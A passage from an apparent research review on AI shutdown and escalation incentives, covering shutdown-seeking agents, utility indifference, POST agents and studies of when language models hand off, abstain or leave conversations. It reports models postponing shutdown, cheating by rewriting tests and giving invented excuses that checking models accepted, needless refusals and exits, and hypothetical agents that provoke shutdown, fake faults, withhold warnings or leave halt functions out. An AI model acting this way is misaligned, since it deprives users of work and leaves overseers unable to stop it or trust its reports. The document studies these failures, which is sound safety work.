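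The draft also suggested two kinds of shutdown, a "happy" one the agent wants and a "sad" one it wants to avoid. Operators could threaten a misbehaving agent with the sad one. This threat is a stronger deterrent than delay, but it gives the agent a reason to resist being stopped, which the proposal was meant to remove.

A third reply is to use shutdown-seeking agents only in development. Developers would test their methods on these agents, then give the agents they release other goals. This limits the harm most, because an agent in a well-isolated laboratory can damage less. It could still manipulate the staff. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that released agents would no longer have the tripwire, and methods tested on an agent that seeks shutdown may not be safe for one that doesn't.

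Conitzer's partial answer to manipulation is that the inner sandbox could open to anyone who solves certain puzzles about what people think and want. If the puzzles are easier than manipulating the operators, an agent that is becoming capable of manipulation will shut down before it can manipulate them. But provocation may not require such understanding, and the simulated car did not need it.

None of these replies reliably restrains an agent that can do serious harm and choose how much. Goldstein and Robinson say that a decisive objection would have to show that no effective environment is possible, and nobody has shown that. But developers have to know that the particular environment they have built is effective before they switch the agent on.

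The comments on Zhang's post raise a separate moral worry. If the agent has experiences, creating a mind that wishes not to exist might be like creating someone in constant suffering.

### When an agent should encourage its own shutdown

Thorstad defends self-caused shutdown in a narrower set of cases, where the agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe, and therefore drops Thornley's ban on causing shutdown requests but keeps the ban on preventing them. For example, an agent that controls a dam might find a fault in its own software that could flood a town. A ban on causing shutdown requests would perversely forbid the agent from reporting the fault and asking the engineers to switch it off.

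An agent might prefer to keep working until it receives a request to stop or finds other evidence of danger. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked because its preference depends on the request. The shutdown-seeking agent in Goldstein and Robinson's proposal, however, prefers to stop whether or not there is any danger.

If the ban were dropped altogether, an agent that created a danger in order to get switched off would violate only Thorstad's remaining condition, that it otherwise pursue its goals competently. It would still obey shutdown requests and do nothing to prevent them. A narrower rule would let an agent bring about its shutdown by truthfully reporting a danger, but not by creating or exaggerating one. That rule would permit the dam agent's behavior but forbid an agent from opening the floodgates to alarm the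 engineers.

### The missing experiments

No published experiment seems to have tested an agent built to seek shutdown. Biyani and colleagues mention the idea among theoretical proposals, but their tests begin when a shutdown request arrives. They point out that an agent would count as fully compliant if it had manipulated its operator into never making a request. An agent that had provoked the request would also count as fully compliant.

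Their results do bear on Conitzer's worry that an agent trained to complete everything it is given will put off its shutdown until it has finished the secondary task. In one test, the language model Kimi K3 confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine and then postponed it, explaining that "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Across the three sets of tasks, Biyani and colleagues labeled putting the task first as the model's stated reason in 12% to 26% of the cases where models failed to stop. An instruction alone might not make models with this habit treat shutdown as their main goal.

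The closest evidence from trained agents comes from Jena and colleagues, whose agent left a room with four coloured doors by the nearest one. The threat objection predicts the same behaviour on a larger scale, with an agent seeking shutdown through its operator because that is the easiest route.

A small grid-world experiment could test this prediction safely. Researchers could give the agent a shutdown button that it can reach only by completing a long task, and add a programmed supervisor that switches the agent off once it has broken a set number of objects. They could then lengthen the task or raise that number. If the objection is right, the agent should abandon the task once breaking objects becomes the quicker way to be shut down, and it should break more objects as the required number rises.

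## Escalation to people by language-model agents

An agent built to seek shutdown would gain from stopping whatever it was doing. Most language-model agents are instead meant to finish what they can and hand over only the decisions they would probably get wrong. How sure an agent should be before it acts alone depends on how disruptive an escalation would be and how much harm an error would do.

### The cost rule

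Suppose the coding agent from earlier has guessed a rule for merging duplicate customers. Asking takes an hour of the engineer's time, and undoing a bad merge takes four. If the agent has a 70% chance of being right, acting without asking leads to an average of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 hours of repair work, so it should ask. At 80%, the average falls to 0.8 hours, so it should go ahead.

Let *p* be the agent's chance of being right, *c* the cost of escalating and *w* the cost of an error. The agent should escalate when:

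*p* < 1 − *c*/*w*

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold minimizes expected cost if the agent judges its own chances correctly. When an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 75%.

Designers can build the same threshold into a reward. Suppose a right decision scores 1, a wrong one −3 and an escalation 0. If the agent's decision has probability *p* of being right, acting has an expected score of *p* − 3 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, which is above zero only if *p* is above 75%. If escalating scores *a* instead, the threshold becomes (3 + *a*)/4.

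| Reward for escalating | Chance of being right needed to act alone |
|---|---|
| −1 | 50% |
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 95% |
| 1 | 100% |

If handing over a decision earns a reward of 0.8, an agent that is 90% sure hands it over, because acting is worth only 0.6 to it. The replacement rate is 0.8 divided by 0.6, or 1.33. The designers may have intended the reward only to make the agent a little more cautious.

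A common scoring scheme in research gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, which suits a task only if an error is twice as bad as an escalation.

The rule so far assumes that whoever takes over gets the job right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption for a small model that can pass its work to a larger one. If the receiver is right with probability *q*, the threshold at the end of the task falls to *q* − *c*/*w*. With an engineer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 65% instead of 75%. Shaikh treats *q* as the same for every job, which is probably too generous, since the jobs the agent fails at may be hard for the engineer too.

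The state of the job at hand-off also matters. In *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026), a weaker coding model passed unfinished work to a stronger one. When the stronger Claude model received the full record of the attempt, it solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 79% when it did the same tasks from the start, and it cost more than twice as much. Passing on the edited files without the record raised the success rate to 72%, and for a pair of GPT models it raised the rate from 68% to 80%. People may cope better with someone else's half-finished work, but *q* for a hand-off depends on more than how good the receiver is at the task.

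### Where language models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds that eight models use when nobody tells them the costs. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. Each model also got a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a high credit score had their loans approved. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate.

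The researchers then found the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time:

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted straight line, the model would escalate most of the time even if it were certain to be right. Some models' responses did not closely follow a straight line, so the exact figures call for some caution. However, the spread between models is too wide to be an artefact. Two models from the same company differed by 38 points, and model size did not predict the direction of the differences.

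None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models were not told how bad an error was relative to an escalation. A threshold of 91% would be about right if an error were eleven times as bad as an escalation. But an operator who swaps one model for another may change the threshold without knowing it.

To infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and compared how often each model escalated with and without it. In 66% of the cases they examined, the model overestimated its accuracy. The estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. A model's confidence did not predict its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B, the most confident of the eight, still escalated most of the time.

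They also tried to move two of the models to the 75% threshold. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as an escalation raised its rate of right choices only from 62% to 64%. Letting it reason at length had no effect by itself, but doing both raised the rate to 79%. GPT-5-mini's rate rose from 65% to 87%.

Fine-tuning worked best. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, calculating the expected cost of an error and comparing it with the cost of escalating. It then chose correctly almost every time, including on the film task, which it had not trained on. But the training taught it only the cost rule, not how to estimate its own chances of being right. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used that in the calculation. At a cost ratio of four, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

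These models were not the strongest available even when the researchers tested them. More recently, Zheng, Yao and colleagues also tested small models, with 1.7 to 9.7 billion parameters, in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026). They wrote 400 short healthcare episodes in which the right action changes with the facts. For instance, an agent should handle a routine request for a repeat prescription, but ask a question if the dose is missing and escalate if the patient then reports signs of a dangerous thyroid condition.

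Although the instructions said that a missed escalation was worse than a needless one, the five models missed between 32% and 97% of the escalations they should have made. Needless escalations were rare, at under 2% for most models. One model usually asked for clarification when it should have called for a person, which is a milder failure than carrying on. The percentages are rough because one author, rather than a panel of doctors, decided the correct actions, but labelling is unlikely to explain such a large difference between missed and needless escalations.

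The models' stated confidence averaged between 83% and 95% and barely changed between right and wrong decisions, so an operator who applied a 75% threshold to it would seldom have caught an error. A set of keyword rules cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24% but raised more false alarms. One rule, meant to catch a numb arm, fired on the words "pharmacy, lot number", which contain "arm" and "numb". When Zheng and colleagues reworded the phrases that the rules looked for, the rules caught none of the reworded phrases.

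Larger models have a similar problem. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, gave 11 leading models questions in maths, medicine and science, and told them that a wrong answer would lose up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, while a model that always says "I don't know" scores 0.

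GPT-5-mini did respond to stated costs in the escalation study, where it could read its accuracy from the hint. In the question-answering tests, the models had to judge their own accuracy, which is closer to what a working agent has to do. This may explain much of the difference in results. Nobody seems to have published comparable thresholds for the strongest models of late 2026, and guessing them from older models is risky because models within the same family differ.

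### Paying a model to abstain

Training affects how often a model abstains far more than instructions do. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite and Qwen, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They scored a right answer 1 and a wrong one −1, and varied the reward for "I don't know". Before this training, Granite was right 47% of the time and Qwen 68% when required to answer.

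| Reward for "I don't know" | Accuracy needed to make answering worthwhile | Granite abstained | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstentions rose sharply as the required accuracy passed its own accuracy. Qwen, which was more accurate, kept answering at higher required accuracies. The test had only about 100 questions, but differences this large would still appear in a bigger test.

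Qwen's extra abstentions at a reward of 0.3 replaced about as many right answers as wrong ones. Abstaining at random would have removed more than two right answers for every wrong one, so the model abstained more often on questions it would have got wrong. An operator would still have received many questions that the model could have answered.

The reward did not always have an effect. On harder maths problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce, and at a reward of −0.25 the model still never abstained. After Jha and colleagues taught it to abstain by example, its abstention rate rose with the reward, from 5% at −0.95 to 98% at 0.1. Likewise, a high reward for hand-offs may have no effect on an agent until it has tried a few. But after the same preparation on the medical questions, Granite abstained only 4% to 8% of the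 time at every reward from −0.5 to 0.1.

Mohamadi and colleagues used puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They kept the reward for abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for errors. With a penalty of 1, the model abstained on about 60% of hard puzzles and 10% of easy ones, and its error rate fell from 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on everything. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on easy puzzles was 97% by step 80 of training, then fell to 10% by step 300. An operator who stopped that run at step 80 would have concluded that the model couldn't do easy puzzles.

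*KARL* (2026) calls this kind of collapse an "abstention trap". The training method compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces the better ones. Early in training, every attempt at a hard question may be either wrong or "I don't know". Abstaining then always scores above the average, so the model learns to abstain before it has found a right answer. Once every attempt is an abstention, none is better than the others, and the method has nothing to reinforce.

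The training method can also move the threshold the designers chose. Some methods divide each score by the spread of scores within a group of attempts. Che and colleagues show that if one attempt answers and all the others abstain, this division cancels the size of the penalty, so the result depends only on whether the answer was right. A penalty of 4.5, which should set the threshold at 82%, then works like a penalty of 1 and sets it at 50%.

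Their remedy is to remove abstention from training, so the model never earns reward by giving up. It answers every question and reports its confidence, and part of its reward is highest when that report is accurate. If the model is right 70% of the time, this part averages 0.79 when it reports 70% and 0.75 when it reports 50%. The operator applies the cost rule to the reported confidence afterwards. In their experiments, this method raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

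### Giving a model a way out

Giving an agent a way to stop can prevent worse behaviour. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in standard coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by rewriting a test. The researchers told the agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the altered tasks and OpenAI's o3 on 49%.

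When the agents could submit a message that flagged the task for a person and ended the run, cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3. Claude Opus 4.1's cheating rate fell much less. On the ordinary versions of the tasks, which the agents could solve honestly, performance dropped only slightly.

Before the change, an agent that failed the tests got feedback and another turn, so it had been told to stop but had no proper way to do so. Some of the cheating seems to have come from that. An operator who makes hand-offs harder in order to reduce false alarms could therefore end up with more faked successes. The agents received no reward for flagging a task, so the experiment shows how an exit affects honest escalation but gives little evidence of how models would use an exit that was rewarded.

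Some chatbots can end a conversation themselves, without anyone taking over. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) calls this "bailing". An early example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had instructions to end a conversation if it became confrontational. Users complained that it did so too often. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations, as a precaution in case AI systems have interests that matter morally. The model may use it only as a last resort, after repeated attempts to redirect the user, and never when somebody may be at risk of suicide or violence.

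Ensign and colleagues gave three open models a way to leave and had them continue real conversations between people and chatbots. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. The higher figures are inflated because the earlier replies came from other models, which raised the rate by up to four times, and because one method produced many exits by mistake. After correcting for both, the researchers estimated a range of 0.06% to 7%.

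The models left conversations with abusive users and people asking for help with crimes, but also conversations about writer's block and normal bodily functions. After a user rightly corrected it, one model left, saying that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. Ensign and colleagues call the needless exits "overbail". Which conversations a model left also depended heavily on how the researchers offered the exit, so these choices are weak evidence of a settled preference.

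They speculate that models, like people, may be more likely to act out in situations that go against their preferences. If so, letting a model leave unconditionally would remove a reason to provoke an exit. Anthropic, however, allows a model to leave only as a last resort, so a model that wanted to leave could in principle meet that condition sooner by antagonising the user. There is no published evidence of this, and nobody seems to have looked for it.

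### Evidence of manufactured escalation

Under the cost rule, an agent that overuses escalation has a threshold higher than the costs justify. A miscalibrated agent may have the right threshold but underestimate its chances of success. Manufactured escalation differs from both because the agent changes the evidence.

There is good evidence of overuse and miscalibration. Llama 3.3 70B would escalate most decisions regardless of its accuracy, which is overuse unless errors are extremely harmful. It was also miscalibrated, underestimating its own accuracy in most of the conditions that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested. Granite learned to overuse "I don't know" when its training gave that answer a reward of 0.3.

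There is much less evidence of fabrication by language-model agents. The closest case is a maths model that Bottman and Oblomkov trained with a high penalty for errors. After training, it answered "I don't know" to problems it had previously solved every time. Taken literally, this is a false report of inability, but the phrase was also the only way to decline a problem, so it may have meant "pass". Declining was also the better choice, because the model's accuracy rose to only about 80% during training and it needed 90% for answering to be worthwhile.

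Their logic puzzles suggest a way to tell these apart. Before training, they fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether a conclusion really followed from the facts. Ten models later learned to claim that conclusions followed when they did not. The probe still ranked a true case above a false one 92% to 99% of the time, although its scores had shifted towards the models' false answers. The models therefore still represented the distinction, even though they had stopped reporting it. Researchers could use a similar probe on a model that says it is stuck, but Bottman and Oblomkov did not try this with the maths problems.

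The abstention experiments were very unlikely to produce fabrication, because they rewarded the model just for abstaining. As in the case of the engineer who accepts every hand-off, the model didn't have to show a fault first, so it had no reason to invent one. The absence of invented faults in these experiments is therefore very weak evidence that models wouldn't invent them.

A better reason for expecting little fabrication at present is that many models are trained on rewards that give them nothing to gain from it. Mohamadi and colleagues describe the usual scheme, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this scheme, a guess never scores worse than abstaining, and a hand-off that receives no reward has a stopping value of 0. This fits the missed escalations in the healthcare episodes. But this reason depends on the reward scheme, and developers are now experimenting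 with rewarding models for abstaining.

Language-model agents could probably invent a convincing reason for being unable to finish a task, since they seem able to invent one for claiming to have finished. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 once justified a change that contradicted its instructions as "backward compatibility", and a second model checking for cheats accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task. On the larger coding tasks, the checking models caught only 42% to 65% of the cheats.

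No developer or operator seems to have published a first-hand account of a deployed language-model agent that faked a fault to be relieved of a task. The driving agent that steered for the road edge is still the clearest case of any kind. A fairly simple experiment, which is still missing, would train coding agents with a large reward for handing off a task, given only if the logs show a fault, and count the faults. If files disappear more often than in a group that gets no reward for handing off, the agents are creating faults so that they can escalate.

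### What false alarms do to reviewers

All three kinds of needless escalation use up the same attention. Suppose an engineer receives 20 requests a day, of which 10 are real. Checking a request takes 5 minutes, and ignoring a real one leads to an hour of repairs. Checking all 20 is worthwhile, because it takes 100 minutes and avoids 10 hours of repairs.

If the agent sends 180 more requests, all needless, checking everything would take 1,000 minutes, which is longer than a working day. Only one request in 20 would be real, so a check would take 5 minutes and save an average of 3 minutes of repairs. The engineer would save time by ignoring all the requests, including the 10 real ones, which are as urgent as before, and spending 600 minutes on repairs.

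Reviewers can reach the same result without doing this calculation. According to long-standing human-factors research cited in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), frequent confirmation prompts lead to alarm fatigue and to *automation bias*, a tendency to trust the machine without checking. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and giving up on reviews when tired or short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit more than trust.

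*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Most such prompts come from the software around the agent rather than the agent's own judgement, so these reports are evidence about reviewers' attention but don't measure how often agents raise false alarms.

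A fabricated fault takes more of an engineer's attention than an honest but needless question. The engineer can dismiss a question about a documented rule in seconds, but if the agent has removed a file, somebody has to restore it and find out why it disappeared.

Each needless request makes the next real one more likely to go unread, so *c* in the cost rule is larger than the minutes spent on one request. If this raises *c* for asking about the merging rule from one hour to two, the threshold falls from 75% to 50%, and the agent should ask less. The healthcare agents were already missing 32% or more of the escalations they should have made, so raising *c* would have made them miss more. They needed to get better at telling which cases to escalate.

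## Reward designs meant to remove the gain from being stopped

Some theorists have tried to remove the gain from being stopped instead of penalising agents for seeking it. *Utility indifference* does this by giving the agent the same expected score whether or not somebody stops it.

### Paying the agent what it would have earned

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person ready to set off explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A capable AI would first disarm the explosives or deal with the person. But if it valued being blown up as much as succeeding, it would have no reason to do either, since a plan that ignores the explosives is simpler.

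Armstrong's rule doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's goals. If there is no explosion, the AI's score stays the same. If there is one, the designers subtract the score the AI could expect after an explosion and add the score it could have expected without one, given everything that had happened up to that point.

Soares and colleagues apply the same idea to a shutdown button. If somebody presses it, the agent gets its ordinary score for shutting down plus a correction:

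correction = (expected task score if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown score if somebody presses)

Both expectations depend on what the agent has already done. The first term is a bonus that replaces the agent's lost task score, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second is a penalty that cancels any value shutdown has in itself, which removes the incentive to cause a press.

Suppose the coding agent expects 10 from its database job and 3 from shutting down. The correction is 10 − 3 = 7, so a press is worth 3 + 7 = 10. If the job goes badly and its value falls to 6, the correction falls to 3 and a press is worth 6. If the stopping value had been fixed at 10, the agent would then have had a reason to provoke a press. Raising the shutdown score from 3 to 1,003 would not change the value of a press, because the correction would fall by the same 1,000.

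Suppose the agent could alarm the engineer at a loss of 1 point. It would expect 9 from the job if nobody pressed the button, and the correction would make a press worth 9 too. The chance of a press no longer matters, so the agent compares 9 for alarming the engineer with 10 for just doing the job, and does the job. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any task value, however little, to make a press more or less likely. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because nothing it does after the press can change the correction.

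### Arranging to be stopped after bad news

Soares and colleagues also found a way for the agent to gain from being stopped. Suppose it will score 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected task score "if nobody presses" is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5.

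By the same reasoning, the agent gains from wild gambles if it can arrange to be stopped whenever it loses. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after any disappointing result, so that the programmers press the button. For example, the coding agent might set up a script that wipes a server if its first test fails. Utility indifference removes the gain from provoking a stop at random but creates a gain from being stopped only after bad results.

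Armstrong avoids this problem in the proof by assuming that the triggering event is independent of everything before it, and recommends something like a quantum measurement as the trigger. But people press shutdown buttons because of what they have seen, so a press usually depends on earlier events.

A possible repair is to base the bonus on what the agent would have scored if something had blocked the press, instead of looking only at cases in which nobody presses. Blocking the press doesn't change the coin, so this score is 5 with or without the arm, and the agent gains nothing by building it. Soares and colleagues suggest reasoning of this kind but leave the details to later work. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses a version called *causal indifference*, which Taylor proposed in 2016.

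### Machines that keep running

Utility indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent writing the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines halt when somebody presses the shutdown button would take a little extra work, which an indifferent agent has no reason to do.

Suppose leaving out the halt function raises the task score from 10 to 10.1 but lowers the shutdown score from 3 to −997, because the machines would keep running after a press. The correction then rises from 7 to 1,007.1, so the agent's corrected score after a press is 10.1. The agent prefers 10.1 to 10 and leaves the function out. The correction cancels any penalty the designers set for a botched shutdown, however large.

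Koen Holtman simulated these incentives in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. The simulated agent runs a car factory and earns a reward of 2 for each petrol car it makes. People will eventually press a button. After that, each petrol car earns the agent -2, and it does better to make electric cars. The agent can give up some production to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

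Holtman first tried to stop the agent from lobbying over when its button was pressed by adjusting the reward for electric cars made after the press. He tested seven values from 0.5 to 3.5, and only a value of 2 worked. At lower values the agent lobbied for a later press, and at higher values for an earlier one. Holtman then used a correction similar to that of Soares and colleagues, and the agent stopped lobbying no matter how effective its lobbying would have been.

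The correction didn't remove every reason to press or disable the button. Lost production discouraged the agent from doing either, but it did one or the other if production rose by just 1% during that step. Similarly, if deleting a large file speeds up the coding agent's job and also alarms the engineer, an indifferent agent will delete the file. To make interference harder, Holtman suggests an agent that stops whenever it no longer receives signed messages from a remote centre, so that disabling the button would require breaking the encryption or attacking the centre.

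The corrected agent also planned as if nobody would ever press the button. It upgraded its petrol line just before the press and never used the upgrade. It let a fault destroy its ability to make electric cars, though it could have prevented this by making one fewer car. Holtman prevented this loss by adding a penalty of 10,000 for any state in which the agent could no longer do a minimum of useful work after a press. The penalty also led the agent to build a second petrol line only if it would stop on command. However, the agent still had no reason to add a stop function to a line that made only engines, because the reward counted only finished cars.

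Because the simulated agent knew exactly how its world worked and planned perfectly, the results show what behaviour each reward favours, but not whether training would produce an agent that acted that way.

### An operator who doesn't know when to press

An agent that is indifferent to being stopped has no reason to fake faults, but it also has no reason to report real ones that call for a stop, unless the designers reward reporting separately. Suppose the coding agent discovers that its merging rule may corrupt the records. Writing a warning would lower its score by 0.1 and make the engineer much more likely to stop it. The agent places no value on the greater chance of a stop, so it expects 9.9 if it writes the warning and 10 if it doesn't, and it doesn't write it.

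Carey and Everitt call a human *vigilant* if the human requests shutdown whenever, as far as they can tell, letting the agent continue would be worse than stopping it. They prove that utility indifference makes an agent safe to instruct, but only under several assumptions. The main one is that an indifferent agent's operator will be vigilant, which is much of what a designer would want the method to achieve. Causal indifference needs the same assumption, but it does give the agent a reason to build machines that can stop, because the agent has to prepare both for receiving a shutdown instruction and for not receiving one.

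Carey and Everitt propose that an agent pursue its task under three explicit requirements: it must keep the operator vigilant, obey every shutdown request, and ensure that it can be shut down at any time without harm. The last requirement prevents the agent from making itself indispensable. Such an agent would be safe by definition, but designers could apply the rule directly only if they had a full account of what the human values, and then they could build an agent to pursue those values instead. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training agents to describe the consequences of their plans.

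### Comparing only runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes indifference between stopping and continuing as a knife edge, because the slightest improvement to either outcome gives the agent a preference again. Holtman's car factory shows how small that improvement can be. Utility indifference is meant to keep the agent indifferent by constantly recalculating the value of stopping.

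Thornley proposes an agent that satisfies "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where length is the number of steps before shutdown. The agent prefers a five-step run that finds three facts to a five-step run that finds two, but has no preference between either of them and any ten-step run. Improving one of two different-length runs without changing its length therefore doesn't make the agent prefer it to the other. Similarly, a person may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

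In practice, an agent with no preference between outcomes chooses among them at random. Thornley argues that this wouldn't make the agent resist or seek shutdown half the time, because real actions almost never fix the length of a run. They only change the odds of each length, and a competent agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference among. Similarly, if a wheel decides which free ice cream you get and you have no favourite, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

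Suppose an agent's job is going badly, and it will lose 5 points in the second step unless somebody shuts it down first. To provoke the operator into shutting it down, the agent would have to give up the 1 point it could earn in the first step.

| Action | Chance of shutdown after one step | Score if shut down after one step | Score if shut down after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10% | 1 | −4 |
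| Provoke | 90% | 0 | −5 |

Working scores −3.5 on average and provoking shutdown scores −0.5, so an ordinary agent provokes shutdown. The agent Thornley proposes compares the two actions separately for each trajectory length. Working scores 1 higher in both columns, so this agent works.

The argument depends on a condition that Thornley calls "Seeking Shutdown is Costly", which parallels a condition for resisting shutdown. For every way of seeking shutdown, the agent must have an alternative that is at least as good at every length and better at one or more. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because time and resources used to seek shutdown can't go directly into the task. The condition fails if the act that provokes shutdown also helps with the task, as when pressing the button raised car production.

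Such an agent may still be reckless and often get itself shut down. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it survives, it earns another $100. Honest work averages $100 and stealing averages $3, but the agent steals because stealing gets it $1 more whether or not it is shut down. Thornley replies that the agent won't resist shutdown, so its developers can retrain it to count theft as a loss.

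The coin problem also remains in a weaker form. If the agent can commit itself in advance using few resources, it may arrange to be shut down after any news except the very best. Thornley calls this "fairly benign", which is reasonable if the main danger is an agent that resists shutdown, but an operator who needs the work done would disagree. Thornley expects such commitments to be rare because they use up resources.

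The proposal is also less useful against hand-offs than against shutdowns. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. A driving agent that hands the wheel to a human and then resumes has received no such signal, so the hand-off doesn't change the length of its run. So it can still prefer the run in which the human's good driving raises its score.

### What the experiments found

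In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in small grid worlds with a reward called DReST, which shrinks when an agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agent can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing lengths at random and performing well at whichever length it gets. The agents learned to do both.

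*Neutrality* is how evenly an agent spreads its choices across run lengths. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores about 0.47. *Usefulness* is the number of coins the agent collects, as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of that length.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models. On grid worlds reserved for testing, DReST agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm.

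They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in a new setting where a model could pay to influence when its shutdown happened. An early version of the results, from Cullen and colleagues, gives these figures:

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
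| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

Another version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* compares four models trained with DReST to models trained on a conventional reward. The share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower with DReST, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little expected gain.

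This is encouraging because the models had not trained on that choice. But after training, Qwen's average probability of paying was still 30%, when in theory it should be zero. The main figures also don't distinguish hastening a shutdown from delaying one, so they provide little evidence about provocation in particular.

### Whether the designs cost too much

Thorstad objects that these agents sacrifice too much performance. Suppose a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five. The agent can collect 1 coin in a two-step run and 100 in a five-step run. An ordinary agent always presses the button. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because it collects every coin available at each length. The loss has no upper limit, since the five-step run could offer any number of coins.

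Thorstad compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes. They reason that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off for having kept the money. Their mistake is to ignore that not paying makes jail more likely.

The higher usefulness scores in the grid worlds don't resolve this objection, because the measure doesn't count what the agent loses by choosing a shorter run. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues recognise the difference.

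The even split between lengths probably exaggerates the loss in real use. Thornley expects a deployed agent to face choices where every length remains possible, and there it would ignore its effect on the odds of each length instead of choosing at random. It could still give up a small gain now for a larger one later. But it would undervalue actions that help mainly by keeping it running, as the theft example shows. That loss may be small for a coding agent that operators rarely stop, but large for an agent that must keep people's trust for months to finish its job.

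Thorstad also doubts that the loss is worth accepting until there is better evidence that agents will resist shutdown. The same question arises about the evidence that agents will seek shutdown. If a company's agents gain from hand-offs only because someone set the credit too high, lowering the credit takes less work than retraining them to ignore how long they run.

### Measures an operator can use now

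Operators can also change what happens after a hand-off. Each of the four measures below reduces one kind of error but may increase the other. If an agent needs help but doesn't ask for it, that counts here as a false refusal, because the agent goes without help either way. The entries are predictions based on the models and cases above, not experimental results.

| Measure | Error it reduces | Error it may increase |
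|---|---|---|
| Charge for every intervention | False acceptance | False refusal, because agents that need help stop asking |
| Score handed-off tasks on their merits | False refusal | False acceptance, if the agent can make a job look hard |
| Return the agent to the same task | False acceptance | False refusal, if the agent really can't do the task |
| Audit a sample of hand-offs | False acceptance | False refusal, if auditors mistake real faults for fakes |

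*Penalizing interventions* is the simplest design. If a hand-off is worth 10 to the coding agent and finishing the job is worth 6, any penalty above 4 removes the gain. A penalty that varies with the agent's mistake, as in HACO, does less damage than a flat one.

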